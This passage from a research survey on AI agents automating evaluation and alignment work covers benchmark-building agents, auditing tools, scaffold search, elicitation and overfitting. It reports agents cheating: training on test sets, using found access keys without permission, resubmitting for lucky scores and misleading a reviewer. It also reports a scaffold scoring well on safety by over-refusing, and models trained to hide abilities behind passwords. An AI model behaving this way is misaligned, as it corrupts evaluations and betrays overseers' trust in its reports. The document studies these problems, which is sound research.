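Two studies from October 2026 used newer models, though neither repeated the AWS experiment. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had Muse Spark 1.1, a model from their employer, Meta, build whole benchmarks for AI research agents. The model had to write ten tasks for each benchmark, along with their environments, graders and reference solutions.

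The building agent improved each benchmark over ten rounds. In every round, Muse Spark itself and a smaller model attempted the tasks, and the builder tried to make them harder. An agent could easily do this by making the tasks impossible, so five LLM judges checked each version for things such as whether the tasks were feasible and whether the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Li and colleagues then selected the version with the lowest Muse Spark score among those that passed every check.

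In one run, the agent had no human direction and chose what to measure. In others, a person gave it either a one-sentence aim or a detailed specification with a selected set of sources. One of the resulting benchmarks tests whether a model can tell if a researcher's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. Another tests whether a model avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed. The table gives the scores of two models that took no part in building the benchmarks. A lower score means a harder benchmark.

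| Benchmark and human input | Nemotron 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice, no human input | 80 | 98.0 |
| Replies to reviewers, one sentence | 81 | 83.1 |
| Replies to reviewers, detailed specification and sources | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Failed ideas, one sentence | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Failed ideas, detailed specification and sources | 52 | 84.4 |

The unaided agent built a working benchmark, but Opus 5 got almost full marks on it, so it was nearly useless for comparing strong models. Detailed direction made the benchmarks considerably harder. This fits the disappointing results METR got that November when it tested whether models could design evaluations.

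The experiment was small, though, with ten tasks per benchmark and only one unaided run, which covered a different subject from the others. The runs with detailed direction also used selected sources, so we can't tell how much the direction and the sources each contributed. Harder tests also aren't necessarily more valid.

Human advice also helped on a third benchmark, which asks models to fix bugs that make training worse without causing a crash. After five rounds Muse Spark was still scoring above 92, so Li and colleagues split the run into two branches. The agent continued alone in one branch. In the other, a person told it to set jobs lasting several hours, use complete files from the original projects instead of excerpts, and grade solutions by testing how the repaired code behaved. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the selected version with this advice and 88.1 without it. None of the advice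 concerned what to measure. Experienced benchmark builders could probably write down much of this kind of advice, as Zhou and colleagues did for EvalAgent.

The LLM judges found several faults that the scores couldn't reveal. In one version, a supposedly neutral file gave away the answer by stating that a table lacked the comparisons a reviewer had asked for. Models scored very highly as a result, but easy questions would also have produced high scores. In another version, the agent claimed to have used a textbook chapter, but the file it had saved was a university department's home page. Agents can therefore catch some validity problems when asked to look for them. However, the judges and the builder were both Muse Spark 1.1, so both would probably miss a fault that this model can't recognise.

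Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvalBuilder*, gave agents a different problem with a known right answer. They started with the known scores of ten models on an expensive benchmark, either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of command-line tasks. An agent received the scores and transcripts of seven of the models. It had 16 hours to write about 50 new, cheaper tasks and a scorer that would rank the models in the same order as the benchmark did.

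The researchers then collected new answers from all ten models, including the three the agent hadn't seen. Their main measure, pairwise accuracy, is the share of model pairs that the new benchmark ranks in the right order. Guessing would give about 50%.

Five agents each built a substitute for each of the two benchmarks. Pairwise accuracy averaged about 53% over the ten attempts, and about 51% for pairs that included an unseen model. The best result, 69%, came from Claude Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench. Most of the substitutes were therefore of little use for ranking models, although all of them ran and produced scores.

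For example, in one attempt, GLM-5.2 combined three kinds of score and adjusted their weights until it ranked 75% of the pairs of visible models correctly. When Zhu and colleagues collected new answers, the benchmark it submitted ranked only 55% of the same pairs correctly. With several weights to adjust and only seven models to match, GLM-5.2 had probably overfitted to noise in the first set of answers.

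The assignment was difficult, and the study didn't compare the agents with humans. Some of the ten models may be so similar that 50 cheap tasks couldn't separate them, no matter who wrote the tasks. The agents also had to reproduce an existing ranking, whereas someone building a new evaluation has to decide what the ranking should reflect.

Agents seem more useful for rebuilding the environment a task runs in. *Trace2Eval* (2026) turns records of real coding sessions into a benchmark of 129 tasks. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the original files and software environment, then replayed the session to check them. The scoring rubrics, however, draw on human judgement.

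### Tests for planted behaviours

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, July 2025) describes an agent that takes a researcher's description of a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and then designs, codes, runs and analyses a test for it. Safety evaluations often test for a bad tendency, and nobody knows whether an ordinary model has it. Anthropic therefore planted each behaviour in a model and counted a test as a success if it could tell that model apart from one without the behaviour.

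The agent's tests succeeded in 88% of runs. Its failures came mostly from a few subtle or rare behaviours. This check is better than Eval@1 because a test that counts irrelevant keywords should usually fail it. It also provides some of the feedback that evaluation work otherwise lacks.

Anthropic's announcement also described the result as 88% of the tests measuring what they're supposed to, which is a stronger claim. Suppose an agent wrote a test for self-promotion that only counted how often a model mentioned its developer. The test would pick out a model told to promote itself, but it would also flag a model that accurately answered questions about its developer.

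The planted behaviours may also be easier to detect than natural ones. The researchers created all ten by adding instructions to the model's system prompt, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Boyer, 2025), a set of reading-group notes on Anthropic's full report. Anthropic warned that artificial behaviours may not be representative. It has since built and released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, because the field lacked a standard test for agents that audit other models.

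Boyer noted that the agent's plans had too many metrics, samples that were too small, unrealistic prompts, and variations between prompts that added no information. Zhou and colleagues also found too many metrics in a different set of evaluations, so this fault is probably common among 2025 models. Even so, the agent had implemented several complex evaluations that Anthropic was already using in its work on production models.

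Anthropic's next tool, *Petri* (2025), made it much quicker to explore a new concern. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, such as a model working for a hospital and discovering a memo about cutting costs. An auditor agent then plays the other people in the scenario, invents tools for the model to use and holds a long conversation with the model. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 dimensions by default, and the researcher reads the most interesting cases. Anthropic ran 111 such scenarios on 14 models, and the UK's AI Security Institute used an early version in its own testing.

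Petri automates a lot of engineering, but people still supply the hypothesis and the scenario. Anthropic found that models weren't very good at inventing high-level strategies, though they could turn one scenario into many similar ones. Audits tended to be more realistic when the instructions were more specific.

The auditor could also accidentally change what a test measured. In one experiment, Anthropic tested whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative. The auditor sometimes set the model up as an ordinary assistant and then asked it whether any authorities ought to know. The researchers noticed that this had become a test of following instructions. Improving the auditor's prompt only partly solved the problem.

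The judge also made errors, sometimes marking a transcript as misaligned contrary to its rubric, apparently because it had found something else worth flagging. Anthropic also found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family. It recommends checking the judge against human-reviewed transcripts before running it at scale.

Bloom, a later tool from Anthropic, automates the scenario design that Petri leaves to people, though someone still has to choose the behaviour to test. Given a description of that behaviour, an agent works out what the researcher wants to measure and why, then writes detailed scenarios, including the simulated user and the instructions for the tested model. Bloom also reports its own estimate of each run's validity, which could help researchers find bad scenarios if the estimate matches a careful reader's judgement.

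### What evaluators already delegate

Working evaluators have divided the job in a similar way. Inspect Evals, a UK-backed collection of evaluations for the Inspect framework, publishes instructions for coding agents that contribute to it in a file called *AGENTS.md*. As of March 2026, the instructions covered repairing evaluations that didn't meet the project's standards, reviewing new ones, fixing failing software tests and writing up results. When repairing an evaluation, the agent rates how confident it is that it understands each checklist item. If its confidence is low, it leaves the item alone and records the uncertainty for a person.

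An agent automatically reviews the code in every proposed change. The instructions list what this review leaves out, including whether the evaluation works, which requires running it, and a set of checks that only people may perform. A person must still review every change before it is added to the collection. This policy shows which checks the maintainers trust agents with, but not how often the agents get them right.

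Apollo said in its February 2026 job posting that it already automates parts of building, running and analysing evaluations. This is similar evidence, but we can't tell from it how much checking the results need.

Inspect Evals also has agents scan transcripts for runs that went wrong, such as those where an agent failed because of a network fault or succeeded by cheating. According to Inspect Evals, this is faster than manual analysis but may miss subtler problems. Li and colleagues used a benchmark called HackBench to measure how well models do a demanding version of this work. It contains 169 transcripts in which a research agent cheated, and the model has to identify the exact commands involved. The median transcript has 264 commands, one of which is cheating.

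The best model, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of about 65 out of 100. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the cheating commands and most of the commands it flags are cheating. Deciding whether a whole run looks suspicious should be easier than finding the exact command, so this score probably understates how useful models are for a first pass. But every transcript in HackBench contains cheating, so the score doesn't measure false alarms on honest runs. In 128 of the transcripts, another model had inserted the cheating, so it may differ from how agents cheat on their own.

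### How often people get it wrong

Human-built evaluations can also run without errors while measuring the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems that people screened to remove unclear instructions and faulty tests. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of them that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of those had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reported.

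OpenAI found flaws in about 82 of the 138 problems it examined (59.4%), so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems were flawed. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that were likely to be faulty. Developers had been comparing their models on this benchmark for years.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable rate of problems in a broader audit, in which an agent examined 168 benchmarks. The agent found critical issues, such as ambiguous tasks or wrong reference answers, in more than a quarter of the tasks. Removing these tasks changed how models ranked and raised their average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%. Expert reviewers and independent bug reports supported the agent's findings. The audit is also some evidence that agents can now do part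 of the work of checking validity, including finding faults that human reviewers missed.

People make many mistakes too, so the fair question is whether agents make more or worse ones on the same assignment. These studies don't answer it. Zhou and colleagues compared AI systems only with one another, and Li and colleagues compared an agent working alone with agents under human direction. Anthropic's announcement gives no success rate for people writing tests for the same planted behaviours.

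The published error rates also come from different stages of the work. EvalAgent's 65% is for first drafts that took about four minutes each to generate, while the faults in SWE-bench Verified remained after human screening and years of use. People would probably do worse than the published benchmarks suggest if they had to submit their first drafts, and agents would probably do better than 65% if they could revise their work for a week with someone else's agent auditing it.

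A direct comparison would give experienced evaluators and agents the same description of a danger and the same budget, then have experts look for faults in the resulting evaluations without knowing who built them. Planted behaviours could provide some of the correct answers to check against. The comparison should also record whether the faults were independent, because several people writing tests for the same danger tend to make different mistakes, so their results can expose one another's errors. By contrast, nine of EvalAgent's 14 failures with Sonnet had the same cause. That made them easy to fix once someone noticed, but if the shared mistake had been about what to measure, all nine evaluations could have agreed on the same wrong answer.

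## Automated search for agent scaffolds and elicitation methods

Building an agent scaffold is easier to automate than writing a new evaluation, because the tasks and the scorer already exist. An engineer can keep whatever changes raise the score, as when tuning a training script, and RE-Bench includes scaffold building among its research-engineering problems. Scaffold building and elicitation are therefore probably the parts of evaluation work most like machine learning engineering. Programs can now run the whole cycle of changing a scaffold, scoring it, and keeping improvements without human help. But the score doesn't show whether a program has tried enough changes, and a program can raise the score without improving the scaffold.

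### How the search works

Researchers in this area often call the scaffold a "harness", which is easy to confuse with the test harness that runs and scores the tasks. Most of their systems work roughly like this:

1. A person supplies a starting scaffold, a set of tasks with a scorer, and a budget.
2. The program runs the model in the scaffold on the tasks and saves the scores and transcripts.
3. A coding agent reads these records, looks for reasons why runs failed, and rewrites part of the scaffold.
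4. The program tests the new version on the tasks and keeps it if it scores higher.
5. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

The third step benefits from a lot of information, because a decision about what to store in memory may cause a failure many steps later. Earlier programs for improving prompts typically gave the model 100 to 30,000 tokens of context in each round. *Meta-Harness* (2026) gives its coding agent access to all the logs and scores from previous attempts.

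A better scaffold can often raise a model's score a lot. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) ran one model on the same set of questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, in five ready-made scaffolds, and the scores ranged from 17.2% to 50.8%. Automated search can match expert work. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports 47.5% on a set of command-line tasks, 2.5 points more than a scaffold that experts had tuned by hand.

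### An agent that rewrites a research agent

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied this method to an agent that does machine learning research. Their employer, Weco AI, had spent two years developing such an agent by hand. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives code, a metric and a fixed dollar budget, and edits the code to improve the metric. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent, including its prompts, memory and rules for choosing which solution to work on next. The underlying models don't change.

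Each task has two scores. The research agent sees a public score while it works, but the outer loop grades it by a private score on data the agent never sees. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if its average private score across all tasks beats the best so far. The tasks cover machine learning engineering, algorithm design and improving the scaffolds of other agents.

In eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's human-designed agent. Because AIDE² had selected the rewrites by this grade, Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four benchmarks that the search had not used. The table gives the results with their standard errors.

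| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (algorithm contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-bench Lite (average percentile) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-bench (improvement, %) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

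The final agent clearly beat the starting agent on the first three benchmarks. Its lead over the human-designed agent is clear only on ALE-Bench, where the human-designed agent did no better than the simple starting agent. The lead on WeatherBench 2 is large but comes from three runs of a single task, and the other two differences are within the noise. So eight days of search roughly matched two years of human development on machine learning tasks and did better on algorithm contests. But the search relied on earlier human work, because Weco's human-designed agent ran the outer loop and the starting agent was a simplified version of an earlier human design.

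Srikanth and colleagues don't give the total cost, but they describe further runs as prohibitively expensive. They allowed up to $5 for each run on ALE-Bench, so testing one agent 10 times on each of 10 tasks could cost $500. A search that graded 100 candidates this way could cost up to $50,000, which is a lot for a small evaluation team but not for an AI company.

A good scaffold engineer might make many of the same changes. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and put its whole history into the prompt. The final agent switches between several strategies and uses short summaries, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. The final scaffold also helped other models. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final scaffold, while Claude Fable 5, a much more expensive model, scored 1796 in the starting scaffold with the same budget.

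The rewrites also fixed a scoring script that had failed every test case whenever one crashed. This was useful, but a search that can change the scoring code could also make a score meaningless, so evaluators would have to review or prevent such changes.

### Searching for safer scaffolds

A search can optimize for more than one score. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) searched for scaffolds that would make a model both more capable and harder to trick into giving harmful answers. It started with seven human-designed scaffolds. In each of 20 generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten more by changing a successful scaffold or combining two. The program scored each scaffold on a capability benchmark and on its answers to attack prompts. It then grouped scaffolds with similar designs, which kept the search from settling on one design too early. Within each group, it selected the scaffolds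 with the best trade-offs between the two scores to change or combine in the next generation.

Rosser and Foerster report an average safety improvement of 79.4% over three searches, each with a different capability benchmark. This figure appears to compare the best scaffold from each search with the safest of the seven original scaffolds, which gave safe answers to 40.8% of the held-out prompts. The chosen scaffolds scored 86.0%, 84.4% and 49.2%, so safety roughly doubled in two searches and improved by about a fifth in the other. They also say that capability stayed the same or improved, but in the search that used a reading-comprehension test, the chosen scaffold scored 62.0 on that test, compared with 78.0 for the best of the original seven.

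One scaffold scored 95.2% on safety by refusing to answer many questions. It scored 49.6% on helpfulness, compared with more than 85% for the original scaffolds. The safety score used in the search rewarded these refusals, so Rosser and Foerster had to notice the problem themselves and exclude such scaffolds when they chose the best ones.

### Fine-tuning by agents

Agents can run a similar loop for fine-tuning. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent ten hours on one GPU to train a small base model, which has learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant, for a particular benchmark. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports recent results, averaged over seven benchmarks and four base models. The base models score 7.5 without further training, and the developers' own finished versions score 51.1. Models trained by GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scored 36.2, and those trained by GLM-5.2 in *TrainExplorer*'s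 specialised scaffold scored 39.0. The two agents therefore closed about 66% and 72% of the gap, respectively.

Results varied widely between the tests behind this average. *TrainExplorer* scored 92.0 on a test of calling software functions, above the 85.0 of the developers' versions, but only 11.4 on competition mathematics, against their 29.2. The developers' versions had far more training than ten hours on one GPU. Even so, an evaluator who relied on this agent would have estimated reasonably well what training can achieve for function calling, but greatly underestimated what it can achieve for mathematics.

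Agents tend to stick with their first idea, which is part of the problem. With the same underlying model, Claude Code switched to a different training strategy in 9.5% of cases, while *TrainExplorer*, which draws on a library of over 300 papers, switched in 37.5% and scored 7.3 points higher.

Agents also cheat. *PostTrainBench* found that some agents trained on the test set, downloaded models others had already trained, or used access keys they had found, without permission to do so. If an agent cheated in these ways while testing a model for a dangerous ability, the model might appear to have an ability it lacks.

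Evaluators can test elicitation methods on models whose hidden abilities they already know. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to elicit it without the password. Fine-tuning worked best. An agent could practise elicitation on such models, much as agents can practise building tests on models with planted behaviours. However, an ability that someone has deliberately hidden may be easier to recover than one that nobody knows about.

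### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Results on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate how much an unsuitable scaffold can understate a model's ability. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and its score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026 by ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, reports a best score of 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% on another. Both harnesses ran the same model on the same private games.

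The standard harness works the same way for every developer's models. Between actions, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness uses context management that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and summarises the conversation when it gets long.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
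| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With maximum reasoning, changing the harness added about 36 points to Astra's score. Astra scored higher with the provider's context management and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

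OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on these games when it had solved open problems in mathematics. They read some of the attempts and saw that the model kept having to work out each game again, because the harness discarded its reasoning after every action and eventually its oldest moves too. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's staff looked for a fault only because the score conflicted with what they knew about the model from elsewhere, though an automated search might well have found this fix, since AIDE² also came up with summarising its history.

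Someone also has to decide which harness suits the question. ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair way to compare models from different developers, but an evaluator who wants to know what people could do with Astra would learn more from the 99.9% result. Comparing models using scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that news reports, including TNW's own, did this when they compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

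### When to stop

Elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, however good the search. If an evaluator tries 50 scaffolds and the best one succeeds on 40% of tasks, she has some evidence that the model can do at least that well, but she doesn't know what a 51st would have achieved. *The Elicitation Game* notes that researchers have sometimes found new abilities in models long after release.

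Waiting for the score to level off isn't a reliable way to decide when to stop a search. AIDE² accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. If Srikanth and colleagues had stopped it after 20 steps without progress, it would have ended at step 26 and missed five of its seven improvements.

METR's guidelines (2024) base the decision on why the model fails. Some failures are "spurious", meaning they have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the model may refuse on ethical grounds, or a bug may cut off its instructions. METR recommends fixing all of these, even when they appear in the final test. If a model reasons badly about a difficult technical concept, no obvious fix exists, so the evaluator should try to improve its performance on practice tasks but still count any such failures in the final test. The evaluator can stop after dealing with the spurious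 failures and addressing either every major type of failure or, if new types keep appearing, the top five.

An AI system could do some of this sorting. One of METR's criteria for a spurious failure in the model's behaviour was that someone could train GPT-4 to recognise it accurately. However, METR called its recommendations informed guesses and hadn't tested whether the categories worked as intended. It hoped that a small team experienced in running such evaluations could do this much elicitation within a month, but warned that finding and correcting failures could take a lot of work.

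At the end, METR asks evaluators to declare that they don't know of an easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They don't have to rule one out, because METR accepted that another team might try 100 strategies and find a large gain within a week. Automated search makes trying that many strategies much more practical, and makes the declaration harder to justify for an evaluator who hasn't run such a search.

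How much elicitation effort is enough depends partly on the threat. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends comparing a model's performance with the skills and resources of different malicious actors. A criminal with a chatbot subscription might try a few prompts, while a government could run a search like AIDE² for months. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and cites research suggesting that it can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The protocol's checklist covers the scientific part, including baselines, pilot studies and reports of methods that failed, but leaves the more intuitive parts to norms that are still developing.

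### Why the best score is too high

Trying more scaffolds makes it less likely that an evaluator will miss an ability, but it also inflates the best score. Suppose she tests 20 equally good scaffolds on 100 tasks, and each has a true success rate of 50%. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. Some scaffolds will be lucky and others unlucky. If their errors are independent, the expected best score is approximately

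p + c × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the true success rate, n is the number of tasks and c is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are scaffolds. For 20 scaffolds, c is about 1.87, so the best score should be near 59%. The winning scaffold would look nine points better than it is, and the search would have achieved nothing.

| Scaffolds tried | 25 tasks | 100 tasks | 400 tasks |
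|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 62% | 56% | 53% |
| 20 | 69% | 59% | 55% |
| 100 | 75% | 63% | 56% |

In practice, the errors are usually correlated because the scaffolds share a model and a set of tasks. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two scores, the expected best of 20 falls from about 59% to about 57%. But searches also adapt to the tasks, which can add to the inflation. In AIDE² and its repeat runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the current best on the public score. A search that relied on the public score might have accepted them.

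This bias also undermines the lower bound. If a scaffold's 59% score is partly luck, the evaluator can't conclude that the model succeeds 59% of the time with that scaffold.

### Held-out tasks and their cost

The usual remedy is to search on one set of tasks and test the winner once on another set not used in the search. In the example, the winning scaffold's expected score on the new tasks is 50%. METR's guidelines require this separation and treat a much higher score on the search tasks than on the new ones as a warning sign of overfitting.

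Several results suggest that the problem is serious. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) found that a prompt optimiser called GEPA greatly improved performance on its original tasks but helped little or hurt performance on new ones. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) reports that scaffold search on command-line tasks improved results on held-out tasks only slightly and didn't beat running the agent more times on the same budget. On long games, however, the search beat a simpler alternative.

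Holding out tasks is difficult when tasks are scarce. If the evaluator splits her 100 tasks in half, the standard error on each half rises from 5 points to about 7. Noise is then more likely to mislead the search, and the 95% margin on the final score grows from about 10 points to 14. She also can't repeatedly use the held-out half to choose between winners, because it would gradually become another practice set. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) used 60 training tasks and 29 to 100 held-out tasks for each benchmark in its search, plus five benchmarks that the search never touched. If each task took three weeks to build, as a PaperBench rubric might, 60 more would take one person over three years.

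Running the tasks costs money too. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) saves computation by testing each new scaffold only on the tasks that best distinguish the candidates and estimating its score on the rest. However, this doesn't create more independent tasks.

Even a large held-out set can miss some overfitting, because its tasks often share quirks with the practice tasks. *Bad Genius* (2026) describes shortcuts that exploit how a whole benchmark works, so they also succeed on held-out tasks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) attributes 89% of the average gain in its scaffold searches to overfitting. Some of the scaffolds contained ready-made solutions for the benchmark's type of problem, and in extreme cases they no longer called the model. In this way, a strong coding agent can write its own knowledge into a weaker model's scaffold, which makes the resulting score a poor measure of the weaker model.

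*Bad Genius* recommends keeping the held-out tasks but also changing the benchmark's conventions, to see whether the gain remains. For a test of hacking ability, an evaluator might move the target files, change the answer format and set up the servers differently. Agents could do much of that work, but someone has to make sure the altered tasks still test the same ability and are no harder than before.

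## Whether the evidence extends to alignment research

Agents can use the same search loop for alignment research, for example to find a way of training a model to be less deceptive. In 2026, researchers tested agents on scored alignment problems like this one and on open research questions that had no score. The agents beat proposals from experienced researchers on the scored problems, but experts firmly rejected their papers on the open questions. The main trials of both kinds used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so model strength can't explain the difference.

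### Agents that fix known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes Claude agents that tried to remove ten alignment failures from small open models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum and a leaderboard. In each round, an agent chose a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agent could change the training objective, build its own data or edit the model's internal activations. It couldn't use benchmark data or copy answers from itself or any larger model, and another copy of Claude read its code to enforce these rules.

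People chose three to five benchmarks for each failure. If the untrained model scored b on a benchmark and the trained model scored s, the method closed this share of the gap to a perfect score of 1:

c = (s − b) / (1 − b).

A method's overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. For example, a method that closed 50%, 20% and 80% of the gap on three benchmarks would score the cube root of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 43%. A method that left any benchmark at or below the starting level would score zero, so the agents couldn't win by improving on just one test.

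| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by best method | Hours to beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the user's goal | 96% | 0.0 |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 14.5 |
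| Social bias | Lets demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% | no human ideas |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | no human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | no human ideas |
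| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's mistaken belief | 26% | 7.4 |

The improvements extended beyond the benchmarks the agents were optimising. On a benchmark the agents hadn't seen, the top method improved on the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, rated the trained models safer for almost every failure in conversations of one, three and five turns. The Petri audit is probably the best of the three tests, because Chen and colleagues didn't use its results to choose anything, whereas they used the unseen benchmark to choose which leading method to audit.

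It is less clear how much the methods harmed the models' other abilities. A method did not pass if the trained model became clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. But the samples were small, so a model could lose about 11 points on one of these tests and still pass. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them.

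### The comparison with human researchers

For the human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to write a plan for fixing one of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers chose, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

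As Chen and colleagues point out, this isn't a direct comparison. The researchers submitted their plans without seeing a score, while the agents could revise their methods after each result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which inflates it. Stronger researchers, such as those at leading AI companies, might have done better.

The scoring rule especially disadvantaged anyone with only one attempt. An idea scored zero if a single benchmark failed to improve, and a researcher who had seen that result might have been able to fix the problem quickly. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked neutrally. The chance to iterate therefore probably explains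 a good part of the agents' lead.

Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment, which compared 30 new runs where agents developed the human ideas with 30 runs where agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so a researcher's opening idea added little once people had supplied the score. However, both groups of agents had read the same published research, so this doesn't show that human ideas are useless. The agents also tended to settle on one family of methods wherever they started. On jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made their methods more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

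Chen and colleagues interpret the results as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers, so automating the search would save the most money.

### Cheating, larger models and an earlier study

A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating, and Chen and colleagues excluded them. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, eight involved misleading the reviewer about a banned plan, and some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The true rate could be higher because the monitor may have missed some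 cheating. Chen and colleagues also warn that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. Sonnet's result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the comparison favours Sonnet because it was optimising for the audit used to grade it. The early version had also already received some alignment training. Anthropic calls the study's results "early positive signals" and notes that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

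An earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, applied the same approach to a problem that is harder to measure. Agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

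Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, according to Anthropic. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have worked 112 hours, so the agents probably had about seven times as much research time. Wen and colleagues concluded that automating this kind of research is already practical.

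The study gives good support to the view that alignment research will be automated early, because supervising stronger systems is one of the field's central problems. But the researchers could score the agents' methods only because they had the correct answers, and nobody will have those when supervising a model that knows more than any person. The researchers had also turned the real problem into a measurable substitute before the agents started, and someone still has to judge how well the substitute represents it.

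### Agents given an open question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that had no existing scoring method. It used "shadow evaluations", in which an agent receives the central question of a paper that isn't public yet and writes its own paper on it. The researchers who wrote the unpublished paper then review the agent's work as they would a submission to a leading conference. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

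The study used two papers. One, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is about whether researchers can break down a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by adjusting the model's weights. This matters for alignment because a model's personality can affect how readily it cheats, for example. The other paper, from the University of Toronto, is about models that make predictions from tables of data. The task is to build an alarm that goes off when new data makes such a model less accurate, before the right answers are known. This is ordinary machine learning research, so only the first case is a direct test of alignment research.

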